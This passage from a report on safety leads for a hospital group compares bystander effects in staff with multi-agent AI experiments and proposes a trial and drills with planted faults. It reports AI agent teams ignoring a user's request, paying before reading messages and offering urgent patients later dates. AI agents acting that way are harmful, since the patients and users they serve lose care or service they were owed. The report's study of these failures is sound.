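Teams generally did worse than the coordinator even when their agents could exchange messages, but the best remedy varied by setting.

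| What the agents shared | What often went wrong | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | In large teams, most agents never did anything | A lead with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first |
| A queue for merging code | Agents did not put the most important changes first | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic | Agents offered urgent patients a later date or another service | Strict instructions to book a visit the same day |
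| A group order or booking | Agents paid before they had read one another's messages | Software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages |

With the computing budget, participation fell as teams grew. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent did something during the task in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of 16. A lead helped teams of every size, and when it had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

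Having a lead made almost no difference to group orders. The researchers reran cases in which Claude Opus 5 teams had ignored one user's request. Teams honoured the request in 46 per cent of plain reruns and 47 per cent of reruns in which only a lead could pay. A lead who hasn't seen the request is no better placed to honour it than anyone else. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73 per cent.

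The clinic is the setting most like the hospital group. An urgent patient needed an appointment that day, so an agent had to move somebody with a routine appointment and rebook them. Opus 5 teams did both in 70.5 per cent of cases, and the coordinator did in 84.3 per cent. In 80 per cent of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was often not the reason for the failure. Clear instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95.3 per cent.

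These results suggest that an organisation should find out why people aren't acting before it chooses a remedy. At the hospital handover, the ward did not know that nobody had examined the woman with sepsis, so a better screen would have helped more than a new manager. With the alarm, four people had the information but nobody had to act on it, so the hospital needs to put someone in charge.

### How far the results apply to people

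Hospital staff and AI agents both divide up work, see only part of the result and may approve a colleague's work without thinking about the whole. The students in the intercom experiment and the agents with the computing budget were both less likely to act in larger groups, though possibly for different reasons.

Concern for their careers could also make people slower to act than the agents, none of which had a job to lose. A nurse who stops a transfer, for example, may annoy the manager who decides on promotions. The law could make people more or less willing to act. Clinicians have a reason to act because they can lose the right to practise if they ignore a danger, but fear of being sued can also discourage people from writing down what they saw.

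The agents also had no memory of earlier runs, while a nurse may remember last winter's crowded corridor and know whom to phone. But long experience can make a warning sign seem normal, as it did at NASA before the Challenger accident.

Hospital staff also talk over coffee, where an emergency nurse might hear that the ward doesn't examine borderline patients until morning. The coders in the ordinary sepsis teams could not talk to one another. A group chat improved safety in some of the newer models, but not reliably. Among people, talking can even add to the problem, because once everyone has discussed a fault, each may assume that someone has reported it.

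AI agents may also be poor at teamwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. If this explains much of the safety gap, the results could exaggerate what would happen among people, who have more practice working together. Poor teamwork can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues' teams did better than single agents at the business goals.

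The most useful evidence for a hospital would come from studies of teams in which each person works with an AI tool. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that had human owners and dealt with other people and agents, but it reports case studies rather than a controlled experiment. The simulated commute that mixed people with AI agents was controlled, but its drivers had no common task and nobody was in charge of safety.

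In a suitable experiment, researchers would form teams from human-AI pairs that had all passed the same test, then randomly assign each team to an arrangement such as no lead, a lead who can only advise, or a lead who can stop the work. Some teams in each arrangement would also get a written specification. Every team would face a danger that nobody could see from a single task. The researchers would record who noticed it, who acted and how long that took, as well as the harm and the cost. They could also require some teams to test the complete process, which would show whether testing itself makes teams safer. The mediation analysis could not establish this.

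The experiment would need many people. Suppose that 40 per cent of teams without a lead would stop the danger, compared with 80 per cent of teams with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 23 teams of each kind, or 414 people with nine in each team. The hospital group has only 100 clinicians, so several hospitals would have to take part.

### Who should hold the role

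Until someone runs such an experiment, the hospital has to rely on evidence from AI teams and research on people. Appointing a safety lead is reasonable because it deals directly with the hesitation that Darley and Latané found. It is also fairly cheap and easy to reverse.

The lead should be a senior clinician who doesn't run a department and isn't judged on waiting times. In a consulting version of their experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, with authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, those teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent did.

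One named person should be on duty at all times. A safety committee can advise, but if the alarm goes to all of its members, each may wait for the others to act. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take about five full-time people, so at night the hospital might give the duty to someone on call.

A lead may also make everyone else less careful. *Would I be Helped?* doesn't address this, but *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they knew someone competent was present. The sepsis experiment can't show whether this happens in teams with a lead, because its main results measure whether any agent acted, and that agent could have been the lead each time. The hospital should therefore keep requiring everyone to report problems and have the lead reply to each report by name, so that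 staff know whether anyone is dealing with it.

### What the lead may stop or change

The lead in the sepsis experiment could change any file. The hospital's lead needs similar authority across departments, including the power to do the following without asking anyone first:

- switch off the triage assistant everywhere, or for one type of patient
- stop transfers to a ward that has nobody free to examine new patients
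- hold back a software change or restore the previous version
- change a procedure that several departments share, until managers can review the decision.

Having to ask permission would delay the duty lead in switching the assistant off. On a bad day, 50 wrong ratings an hour might get past the clinicians. If the alarm goes off after 12 minutes and the lead switches the assistant off ten minutes later, the total will be about 18, which is within the 20 that nurses and senior doctors can correct. If the lead has to wait for permission and switches it off an hour after the alarm, the total will be 60.

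Switching off the assistant also has risks, because clinicians work more slowly without it and may have lost some of their skill. The lead should know the results of the latest drill before having to decide. The hospital should also accept that some stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If it punishes the lead for the first unnecessary stop, the lead will probably wait longer next time.

The lead should not have to approve every change. A general sign-off rule, like the one press reports attributed to Amazon, would create a queue and leave the lead less time to look at how the departments work together.

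The hospital's board should decide how much safety it is willing to pay for, and put the answer in a written specification. The sepsis agents had two goals that they could not both meet and no instruction about which came first. The crew of the Tupolev over Überlingen had a similar problem. The hospital's specification might read:

> 1. No more than 20 wrong ratings a day may get past the clinicians.
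> 2. A clinician examines every borderline patient at least once every two hours.
> 3. When the override alarm goes off, the duty lead decides within ten minutes whether to switch off the assistant.
> 4. These rules take priority over any target for waiting times or costs.

The fourth rule will sometimes be expensive, and the board may prefer a different one. But if the board leaves the rule out, a tired clinician will have to make the choice during a night shift. The specification must also name who is responsible for each rule. If the hospital has done an STPA, the control diagram will show which decisions nobody is currently responsible for.

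### How to tell whether the role works

A job title and a record of regular meetings show only that the role exists. To find out whether it works, an assessor can look for the three behaviours that Srinivasan and colleagues looked for in their teams.

| Question | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone test the whole process? | Staff follow simulated patients from arrival to the ward, including at night | Each department has passed its own test |
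| Does anyone notice harm? | The time it takes someone to report a planted fault | Nobody has reported an incident |
| Does anyone fix it? | A repeat test no longer finds the fault | A committee has discussed it |

The planted fault should be one that no department would consider its own, such as an examination request that goes to a doctor whose shift has ended. The hospital could run 12 such exercises with simulated patients, giving the lead full powers in six chosen at random and keeping the old arrangements in the other six. With so few exercises, only a large difference would be convincing, but a lead who makes only a small difference may not be worth the cost. The hospital should run at least one more exercise while the lead is unavailable, to find out whether anyone else steps in.

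The assessor should also ask a few people on the night shift who is allowed to switch off the assistant. If they give different names, the hospital still has the problem it had on the morning of the alarm. Records of past stops are harder to interpret, because a lead who has stopped nothing in two years may have had no reason to, or may not have dared. A planted fault is a good way to find out which.

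Finally, the hospital should keep a record of what the lead asked for and what managers refused. Suppose the lead asks for another night doctor in October, the board says no, and in January a patient deteriorates on a ward where nobody is free to examine them. The lead is the obvious person to blame unless investigators can see from the record that the lead had identified the danger and that only the board could pay for another doctor.
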